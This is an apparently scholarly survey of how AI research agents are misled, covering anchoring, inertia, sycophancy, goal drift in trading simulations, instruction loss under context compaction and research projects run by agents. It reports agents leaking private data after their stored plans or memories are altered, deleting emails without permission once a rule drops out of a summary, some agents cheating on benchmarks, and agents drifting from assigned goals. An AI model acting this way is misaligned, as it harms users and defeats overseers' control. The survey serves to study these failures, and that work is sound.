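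The limit of three tool calls allowed only one search and two document openings. An agent that opened both conflicting documents had therefore seen one source for each answer and couldn't know that the collection as a whole supported Ashdown. Declining to choose was a reasonable response, and GLM-5 did so in 89% of its runs. This partly explains why the effect on GLM-5 was small, since a refusal doesn't count as adopting the wrong answer.

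Document order affected Opus 5's answers mostly by changing which documents it opened. With the misleading document first, it opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs and never gave the wrong answer in those. In the other 142 runs, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax opened such a document in 181 runs but still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them, so it judged badly even after finding the evidence. The size of the order effect also depended on the set-up. For Opus 5, it ranged from 7 to 36 points across four versions with different budgets and first pages.

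In the classic psychological experiments on anchoring, people's estimates shift towards an arbitrary number, and *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that the estimates of six small open models mostly did too. Such a number deserves no weight. An agent that gives the first search result some extra weight isn't necessarily making a mistake, though, because search results are evidence and a good search engine ranks better pages higher.

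### A history of dead ends

People often stick with a failing project because they have already invested in it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) traces research on this habit to the late 1970s and lists as one explanation that people feel accountable for the choice that started the trouble. A research agent keeps a record of its earlier searches throughout its run, so it might persist in a similar way.

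In one of Xiao and Yu's worlds, the agent has to find out which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The productive route leads through a visiting delegation to its leader, then to her biography and the founding record of Cobalt Laboratories. An unproductive route begins with the organizing committee and leads to an unrelated company. The researchers inserted up to ten searches along the unproductive route into the agent's history, as if the agent had made them, and told it to continue. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. The researchers counted a change of strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

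A long history might distract an agent whatever it contains. The researchers therefore compared the dead ends with a neutral history of the same structure and almost the same length. The results for Qwen3-Next show how the two effects separate:

- no history: 100% of runs changed to the productive route
- ten neutral steps: 87%
- ten dead-end steps: 23.5%

A long history alone accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead ends account for the other 63.5.

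Qwen3-Next was an extreme case. Length alone had no effect on the other eight models tested. Dead ends reduced changes of strategy by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven of them and not at all in MiniMax. Even in the most affected of these seven, about 83% of runs still reached the productive route. (Xiao and Yu couldn't run this test on Fable 5, whose safety filter blocks invented tool histories.)

In an exploratory version closer to real use, the agent started with no history, but its first five searches favoured dead-end documents. Many agents stopped before they reached a normal search. Qwen3-Next reached one in only 12.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38.8%. Opus 5 almost always did, and it changed strategy in 85% of all its runs. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the early stopping the dead ends caused. The figures do suggest that counting later changes of direction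 misses agents that give up.

### Judging one's own search

If a sense of responsibility made agents persist, they should persist less with someone else's work. Xiao and Yu tested this by giving the agent a written summary of the dead-end steps, introduced either as its own work or as notes from a previous assistant. The attribution made no detectable difference to how often any model changed strategy.

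Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, seem to have found the opposite. They describe an inertia bias, in which a model judges the results of a query or plan less objectively because it produced that query or plan. Their benchmark, IBIS (Inertia Bias in Information Seeking), gives the model a task and a list of real Google results, and the model must choose its next step. In 245 cases the results are clearly irrelevant, so the model should search again. In 209 cases at least one result looks relevant, so it should open a page. Three human annotators agreed on the right step in every case.

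Each model saw the same results in two modes. In agentic mode, the search appears in the model's own earlier turn of the conversation. In observer mode, the results arrive as outside reference material. The table gives the share of wrong decisions:

| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, observer | Relevant results, own search | Relevant results, observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
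| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.2% | 18.4% | 4.8% | 8.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.9% | 12.7% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 37.6% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-max | 73.9% | 58.8% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.6% | 40.8% | 2.4% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 74.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

All six models rejected both irrelevant and relevant results more often as observers than in agentic mode. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a greater readiness to search again rather than better judgement. Accuracy still rises by 5 to 15 points if relevant and irrelevant results count equally. But nearly all the errors in agentic mode came from opening a page too readily, so a model that just searched again more often could show the same gain.

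The bias may cause errors in practice. Zhang and colleagues read the runs of a GPT-4.1 agent on a standard set of research questions and judged that it had followed irrelevant results after 24% of its searches. They concluded that this led to a wrong answer in 13.5% of subtasks. Their remedy is to isolate the agent's judgments about search results from its history.

Zhang and colleagues' results probably differ from Xiao and Yu's because the two teams changed different things. Xiao and Yu changed the sentence that introduced the summary but left the summary in the user's message. Zhang and colleagues moved the search from outside material into the model's own turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast when models rated actions for risk or correctness. Stating who had produced the work had little effect, while placing it in the model's own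 turn made ratings more lenient, most of all when the model had really produced it.

The two teams also measured different behaviour. IBIS scores a single decision right after a bad search. Xiao and Yu's agents had 12 calls to recover, and a single productive search counted as a change of strategy, so an agent could waste several steps and still pass.

Ownership also may not be what makes the turn matter. In agentic mode the model has just searched, and the usual next step is to open a page. In observer mode it hasn't used any tool yet, so a search is a natural first step. The gap could partly reflect these habits about the order of steps. One could check by letting the model make an unrelated search of its own before it receives the results as reference material.

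### A wrong suggestion from the user

In Xiao and Yu's third experiment, the user asks a question, names a candidate answer, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check. In each world, three documents support the right candidate and three support the wrong one. The evidence for the right candidate is better because it comes from first-hand records made at the time rather than later attributions. The agent has eight tool calls.

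The table compares runs in which the user named the wrong candidate with runs in which the user named nobody. Counter-evidence means documents that support the right answer:

| Model | Loss of accuracy, in points | Search returned counter-evidence | Agent opened counter-evidence | Gave the wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 12% |
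| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 75.5% → 75.5% | 73.5% → 75.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 79.5% → 80.5% | 76.5% → 78.0% | 1% |
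| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | 77.0% → 79.0% | 76.5% → 77.0% | 0% |

(The last column covers only runs with a wrong suggestion. It counts incorrect answers that mention the suggested name, so it can include a few in which the agent chose someone else.)

The two GPT-5.6 models lost over 40 points of accuracy because their searches rarely returned counter-evidence. Luna's queries contained the suggested name 79% of the time, compared with 14% when the user named nobody. The share of its searches that returned mostly documents for the wrong candidate rose from 40% to 84%. Qwen3-Next still found most of the counter-evidence but often didn't open it. GLM-5 and Haiku opened it about as often as before and answered wrongly anyway. Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy in three of the Claude models.

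Entering the suggested name is a reasonable way to check a suggestion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reviews psychological work on this "positive test strategy", in which people look for what they would expect to find if their hypothesis were true. It can be efficient, especially when what they are looking for is rare. Luna's mistake was to stop after entering the suggested name. When the user's suggestion was correct, the same habit helped, and Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points.

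### Opening counter-evidence without using it

Xiao and Yu tried to repair the damage with an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering. They tested it on six models, again with a wrong suggestion from the user:

| Model | Change in runs that opened counter-evidence, in points | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 |
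| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

Opening more counter-evidence helped the models that had lacked it. GLM-5 had been opening it all along, so the instruction must have changed how it used the documents. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and did worse. Perhaps it sometimes favoured the right answer already, and the instruction made it look for reasons to doubt that answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax also did 12.5 points worse under a more neutral instruction to open at least one source for each candidate. Even when the user hadn't suggested anyone, MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 23% of the runs in which it had opened counter-evidence. It seems to weigh conflicting documents poorly, and reading more of them doesn't fix that.

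An agent can even raise the right objection to its own result and then reject it for bad reasons. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro tested a hypothesis on artificial data it had generated. It reported that no model exceeded 85% accuracy and concluded that the hypothesis was wrong. It asked whether its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the idea with three arguments that didn't address it. An earlier, easier version of its data had produced 100% accuracy on the same task.

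### Testing only what fits the guess

Agents also favour their own guesses when no user has suggested anything. In a classic 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects the rule is "numbers rising by two" will try 8-10-12 and hear that it fits. The true rule was any three increasing numbers, so only a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1-2-3, can reveal the mistake.

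*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a version of this task with new rules and up to 45 tests. Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning proposed a triple that conflicted with its current guess in only about 12% of tests and found 41% of the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 40% of tests and found 73%. The paper also tried two instructions borrowed from psychology, one to try an opposite triple and the other to look for two complementary rules at once. They raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in the six configurations with extended reasoning. In the five without it, the instruction to look for two rules lowered the average from 19% to 13%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

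An agent also tests its hypothesis when it searches. If it suspects that the school district's electric bus works well in winter, it can search for winter success stories or for cancelled routes, but only the second search is likely to prove the agent wrong.

### Stated beliefs in data analysis

The user's view can also influence how an agent analyses data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each under three prompts. One was neutral. Another told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces this support and wanted tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible methods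 and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

The stated belief hardly changed the results. The average estimated effect stayed between −0.007 and −0.008 standard deviations for both agents. The human teams that opposed immigration had found an average of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the belief did change which methods the agents chose. Claude Code tended to include more countries and Codex to build more elaborate models, but none of the individual changes was statistically detectable.

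Under the explicit instruction, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although its estimates changed little. Codex went from three to five. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, compared with eight under the instruction. But missing rules can't explain the whole reversal. Only 12 plans lacked a rule under the instruction, so at least six of the 18 runs that declared support had one. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support. Claude Code also ran about 53 analyses per run under the neutral prompt, compared with 18 for Codex, so it may have had more results to choose from.

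The reversal was mostly output-level corruption, because the agent produced similar estimates but drew a different conclusion from them. The agent was also following an instruction rather than being sycophantic. The study provides little evidence that merely mentioning a belief changes an agent's estimates, though it covers only one question and two agents.

### Evidence that follows the user's guess

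Selective evidence can mislead a user who reasons perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves this for a user who picks a hypothesis in proportion to how likely it seems and then receives evidence generated as if that hypothesis were true. If *d*₀ is what the user knew before, *d*₁ the new evidence and *h* any hypothesis, then averaged over many such users

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

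On average, the new evidence leaves belief exactly where it was. Each individual user, however, becomes more and more certain.

Suppose a test report on the bus has a 70% chance of being favourable if the bus copes with winter and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Half of the users guess that it copes, and an assistant shows them ten reports, seven of them favourable. If they treat these as a fair sample, the odds that the bus copes become (0.7 / 0.3)⁷⁻³, or about 30 to 1, which is 97% confidence. The other half guess that it doesn't cope, see three favourable reports out of ten, and become 97% confident that it doesn't. The average belief is still 50%, and none of the users have learned anything about the bus.

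The paper's experiment put 557 people through a version of Wason's task in which a chatbot supplied the triples. The rule was that all three numbers are even, and each participant made a guess in each of three rounds. When the triples were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, about as few as with a chatbot instructed to confirm the participant's guess (8.4%). Average confidence, on a 100-point scale, rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 with random numbers.

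The chatbot told to confirm the participant's guess picked triples that fitted both the guess and the true rule, so its examples were accurate. Flattery itself seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. Participants whose chatbot was told to praise them, but not which triples to show, found the rule in 11.8% of cases.

The experiment shows an effect on participants' next guess, but it doesn't test their next query because they didn't write any searches. An effect on later searches is plausible. The paper cites Leung and Urminsky's finding that people tend to search for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and don't notice the slant. A user who is more confident after a first report might well ask the agent a narrower question next time.

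### Different triggers, similar queries

These biases and planted evidence start from different things but can lead to much the same next step. The example is again the school district's question about electric buses:

| Influence | Trigger | What happens in the example | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | What the user believes or wants | The user writes that the bus surely copes with winter | Search for winter success stories |
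| Anchoring | What the agent saw first | The top result describes a successful winter trial | Search for more about that trial |
| Confirmation bias | A hypothesis the agent already favours | The agent has concluded from its reading that the bus copes | Search for further evidence that it does |
| Inertia bias | The agent's own earlier action | A query about battery heating returned nothing useful | Open one of the results anyway |
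| Planted evidence | Material that someone wrote to mislead | A dealer's page claims that driver training restores winter range | Search for driver training |

Xiao and colleagues, who measured how the order of documents changes what agents read, describe an agent's query in round *t* as

*Q*ₜ = *f*(*H*ₜ, *U*ₜ)

where *H*ₜ is the search history and *U*ₜ stands for chance. If the user's message counts as part of the history, all five influences enter through *H*ₜ. This is why the query alone often can't show which of them was at work. To find out, one has to change a single part of the history and run the step again: delete the user's opinion, reverse the results, move the earlier search out of the model's turn or remove the suspicious page.

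Not every case is plan-level corruption. For example, MiniMax's failure to use the documents it had opened changed its answer but not necessarily its search. Four of the influences don't require an attacker, but an attacker could still exploit them, for instance by getting a page to the top of the results.

Sycophancy and susceptibility to planted evidence may share a cause. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added false claims to factual questions that four recent models had answered correctly, and varied the source of the claims. The models followed a false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when the user believed it. Results from a lookup tool, which is how planted pages reach a research agent, were especially persuasive. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that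 changed their answer sided more often with the source.

Wanting to please the user explained little of this, since the models deferred to the user's belief about equally whether they expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. Instructions against sycophancy reduced this deference but also made models less willing to accept claims from reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the recent models). Training or prompting an agent to resist its user might therefore also make it slower to follow a good lead.

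### Sycophancy in searching and in answering

Shapira and colleagues measured what models answered, not what they looked up, and the two can differ. In their tests without search, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, 78% of the time. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, where it could look things up, wrong suggestions did not detectably reduce its accuracy. The two studies used different questions and wording, so the comparison isn't clean, but a test of answers alone would have poorly predicted how Sonnet 5 behaves when it can search.

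GPT-5.6 Sol shows the reverse. After a wrong suggestion from the user, it seldom found evidence against it, but in the 66 runs in which it opened such evidence, it never gave the user's answer. What might be called deference was almost entirely in its search. Those 66 runs may have differed from the rest in other ways, because they were not selected at random.

Xiao and Yu's record of query direction comes closest to a separate measure of sycophancy in what an agent looks up, but it doesn't isolate sycophancy. Their search tool matches keywords, so a query that repeats the suggested name returns pages containing that name whether or not the query was sycophantic. Xiao and Yu say the effect could be confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. They also let agents form their own hypotheses, which had smaller and less consistent effects on accuracy. But those hypotheses differed from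 the user's in content and were sometimes right.

A cleaner test would combine the two designs. The same wrong hypothesis would come from the user, a document or the agent's own earlier turn, and the agent would search by meaning instead of keywords. Researchers would score its queries before it wrote any answer. If the queries favoured the hypothesis more when it came from the user than when it came from an equally credible document, the difference would be sycophancy in what the agent looks up.

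## Simulations of drift over long tasks

Xiao and Yu gave their agents at most 12 tool calls, so their experiments show how a history of dead ends affects the next few searches but not what happens over a long task. Goal drift is an agent's departure from its assigned objective over such a task, and agenda drift is the form it takes in research. Researchers have mostly measured goal drift in simulations, where they know the right action at every step.

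### A fund manager under pressure

The method comes from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), which puts a language model in charge of a fictional firm's stock portfolio. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start, gives it one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step is one trading quarter, in which the agent sees new prices and can buy and sell. News articles and emails from stakeholders contain arguments for a competing goal, such as profit, but no instructions to change course. Stocks that serve one goal work against the other, so the agent's trades show which goal it is following.

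The drift score compares the share of the budget, *s*, that the agent invests in line with its goal in two runs:

drift = *s*(without pressure) − *s*(with pressure)

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Negative differences count as zero, so chance variation between runs tends to raise the average.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted when the system prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to minimize emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to maximize profit. Telling the agent to completely ignore the competing goal significantly reduced drift in every case.

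In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to minimizing emissions. A research agent does something similar when it reads up on battery chemistry before returning to a question about school buses. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, some of which had a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). In general, agents drifted more by failing to sell stocks that conflicted with their goal than by buying them.

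To find out why agents drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so the length of the text doesn't explain it. They then restored the profit phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The test is also indirect, because an agent that copies random strings can't trade, which counts as drift but isn't the same as adopting another goal.

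### Taking over from an agent that had drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models and changed the score so that an agent could recover from a lapse. When the whole budget is invested, the score is the share of the portfolio in the wrong stocks. The agent's goal was profit, and it received messages arguing for lower emissions. Over 30 quarters and ten runs per model, GPT-4o mini drifted, but every newer model's score stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations.

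The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten quarters. In another test, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters and traded for ten more before a newer model took over. A third test used each model's own record. The model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make lower emissions the goal, without announcing the change.

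| Model | After GPT-4o mini gave in to pressure | Consistently reached zero drift after GPT-4o mini's temporary goal | Adopted the new goal after its own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the goal | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually saw the goal but pursued it poorly | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | No | Yes |
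| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually saw the goal but pursued it poorly | No | Mostly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Typically drifted to some extent | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | No | No |

A model that keeps to its goal under open pressure may still lose it after reading a record in which another agent gave in. Obedience to the system prompt didn't predict which models would resist this inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it readily inherited drift.

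The takeover changed two things at once, because the new agent received GPT-4o mini's portfolio as well as its record. After the temporary goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, so their drift was partly a failure to undo GPT-4o mini's decisions. In the pressure test, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse after taking over.

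The effect was much weaker in a second simulation, in which agents ordered the queue in an emergency room. They were assigned to put insured patients first but were pressured to put the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B remained noticeably off course after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than trading. In the trading test under pressure, all the takeovers started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might have led to more or less drift.

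### What a research agent might inherit

Suppose one session of the school district's research has drifted from winter range to driver training, and a new session continues from its record. The trading results suggest two risks. The new agent might keep writing queries about driver training, as Qwen3-235B kept buying the wrong stocks. Or it might return to winter range but leave the notes on driver training in the report, as other models held stocks they should have sold. Checking only its new queries would miss the second problem.

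A trading simulation can't show how often this happens in research, mainly because a research agent often has good reason to follow its predecessor. For example, the earlier session may have found evidence that driver training matters. In the simulation, the researchers sorted the stocks in advance into those that served the goal and those that didn't, but nobody can sort subtasks that way before the research is done. The simulated agents also chose between two openly conflicting goals, whereas a research agent can drift while sincerely working on the original question. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) applies the method to more realistic programming tasks and identifies accumulated context as one likely cause of drift, but there too the agent has an explicit rule to break.

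Handing over a short summary instead of the full record might help prevent inherited drift, but it can lose some of the benefit of experience. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this loss in 56 small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. In a chain of eight agents, each agent played one round and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. That is enough space for all the rules, and agents that received such a note from the designer nearly always succeeded. But compared with a single agent that remembered all eight rounds, the chains lost 19% to 48% of what the six models gained from experience.

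Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. An agent that saw only the previous note and its own round couldn't work out a rule that takes several rounds to recognize. In the worlds where the loss was largest, letting the writer of each note read the records of all earlier rounds recovered 70% to 82% of it for the stronger models, with notes of the same length. Passing on the complete records removed the loss.

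The best handover therefore seems to depend on whether the previous agent did good work. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that, in programming, passing on less of a weaker model's record helped a stronger successor, while removing a stronger model's record harmed a weaker one. A research agent may not know which kind of record it has received. One compromise would be to have a fresh agent write the handover note from the full record, with the user's original question attached word for word. Liu's results suggest that such a note would preserve more of the findings, but the experiment didn't test whether it would pass on less drift.

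### Altered plans and poisoned memories

An agent that stores its plan outside the model's context window, as Anthropic's lead agent does, gives attackers another point of entry. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) altered the stored plan or memory of two GPT-4o web agents without changing the user's request or the web pages.

Without extra defences, both this attack and ordinary prompt injection got the agents to leak private data in more than 80% of cases. The researchers then added warnings to the system prompt and marked web content as data rather than instructions. Ordinary prompt injection then succeeded far less often, but the most effective alterations still worked in 46% of cases against Agent-E, which has a separate planner, and 63% against Browser-use, which doesn't. This is probably because the markings apply to outside material, while the agent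 treats a stored plan as its own work.

Agent-E's planner rejected many added steps that had nothing to do with the user's request, but it was much worse at rejecting steps that fitted the topic. When the added step dictated an answer to a question of opinion, Agent-E gave that answer in 94.7% of runs, compared with 18.7% for questions of fact. Many questions that users ask research agents fall between fact and opinion, such as which bus a district should buy.

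These figures show how much harm an altered plan can do, but not how easily someone could alter one, because the researchers edited the stored text directly. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who couldn't read or edit the memory and had only one conversation with an agent that saves its conversations. The agent later retrieved the poisoned entry for up to 35.4% of questions on the attacker's chosen topic. The attack succeeded on up to 76.6% of questions, apparently counting only those for which the agent had retrieved the entry. It still worked after the agent had saved many harmless conversations, but the attacker needed detailed access to the underlying model to prepare it. The entry made the agent give a fixed answer, so the study doesn't show whether a poisoned memory can redirect an agent's research.

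### Instructions that drop out of summaries

A plan can also lose something important without an attacker. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a task outgrows that limit, the software around the model usually has it summarize the history and continue from the summary, a process developers call compaction.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a spending limit, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule when the full history was in its context. After the history was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of 189 runs, and two of them did so in 59%. Models that never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so one compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect. In a smaller test, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

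The missing text caused the violations. Agents broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary kept it. With one model, Chen restored the rule to a summary that lacked it, and violations fell from 60% to zero. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for house rules but only 6 for norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. An instruction to a research agent, such as "don't rely on the manufacturer's own range tests", is closer to a house rule. The summaries were deliberately short, though, and longer ones preserved more rules.

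In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted user instructions into existing records of about 100,000 tokens, including research records, and compared several ways of shortening the records. An average of only 17% of the instructions survived across all scenarios, and survival in the research records ranged from zero to 19.6%. On longer records, GPT-5.4-mini kept 26% of the instructions with one summarizing prompt and 98% with another that had a section for constraints, but the better prompt kept only 6.7% in long chats. A separate small model that listed the user's instructions as they came in preserved more than 90% in every scenario.

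In one test, an agent was told to suggest emails to delete but wait for permission before deleting any. It never deleted an email without permission before compaction, but it did so in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

Stronger models lose fewer instructions, but they still lose some. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they began.

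In 44 real programming sessions, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but roughly 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Ordinary performance tests can miss this loss. For the two models with the largest working memory, more frequent compaction barely changed task scores, because the agents could reread their own files. A research agent can likewise reread its notes on the buses, but if an instruction to ignore the manufacturer's tests was only in the conversation, the agent can't recover it from its files.

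Compaction can remove an agent's reasons as well as its rules. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a programming agent that had decided how to do exactly what its user asked. Compaction removed that decision, and the agent's behaviour changed.

An instruction can survive a long task but no longer read as a requirement. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated office tasks in which one agent correctly noticed that an action needed approval and then handed the task on. The requirement always survived when the handover copied it directly. After several rounds of summarizing, 97.2% of handovers no longer presented it as a condition, though some still mentioned it, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. In the school district's research, "don't recommend the bus until you have found its winter range" could turn into "winter range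 may vary". The next agent would then know that winter can affect the bus's range but have no reason to look up the winter figure.

Checking only the agent's final actions can miss this damage. In another test by Sun and colleagues, a prompt to check for authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but the handovers were as defective as before.

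## Records of AI agents running their own research projects

In a real research project, unlike a simulation of goal drift, nobody knows the right action at every step. Other studies therefore simply record what agents do with a broad question, days or weeks to work on it, and no attacker to mislead them.

### Two questions graded by the people who had studied them

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts to receive a different kind of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and access to graphics processors and the web. The original authors then reviewed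 the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both projects, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, an author of the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they didn't work, concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". But the authors were impressed by the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, so most of the trouble came from what the agents did after that.

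Agents in pilot runs settled on an approach too soon, so Kirgis and colleagues barred later agents from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent rated their exploration as sufficient. The rule didn't help much. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it got basic positive results from the first, dropped the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it stopped looking for approaches and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

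The order of the tests made this worse. The agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis and tested it on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked. Small tests often miss real effects. Suppose, for illustration, that each test has a 40% chance of detecting a real effect. The agent will then wrongly drop a sound idea 60% of the time, and three in a row 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time. Because it starts with its best ideas, the one that survives tends to be among the weakest.

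Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They could have handed the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. The rules of the experiment may be partly responsible, since each agent had to deliver a paper and couldn't just report that it had found no answer.

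Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, so the two projects are fairly clear cases of corruption in the research plan without an attacker. However, the unsupported claim that no detector could exist is also a fault in the output.

The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and reports nearly all the same failures. But this agent kept trying hypotheses until it had spent most of its money, and only then began to test one at scale. It seems to have committed too late, so premature commitment may not be the general problem, though both models judged poorly when to stop exploring.

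Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They also had their own answers to the questions and may have preferred those to the AI's. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

### Ten weeks on one network

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) provides a longer record. One agent spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network and ran roughly 100 experiments. The network could compare channels, the separate feature maps it computes from an image, but couldn't use the standard method of comparing positions in the image, so most published tricks didn't apply. Each experiment changed one thing. If accuracy rose, the change became part of the current best design, which the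 researchers call the champion. Otherwise the agent undid it.

The first change produced 21 of the 27 percentage points that the agent gained on its first benchmark. Progress then nearly stopped. Only six of the 29 experiments from 14 to 42 helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The agent kept producing ideas but didn't notice that this kind of idea had stopped working. The researchers ended the plateau by giving it access to scientific literature, allowing it to edit code and asking it for new mechanisms. The share of experiments that changed the network's code, rather than just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Because the researchers made all three changes at the same time, the results can't be attributed to the literature alone.

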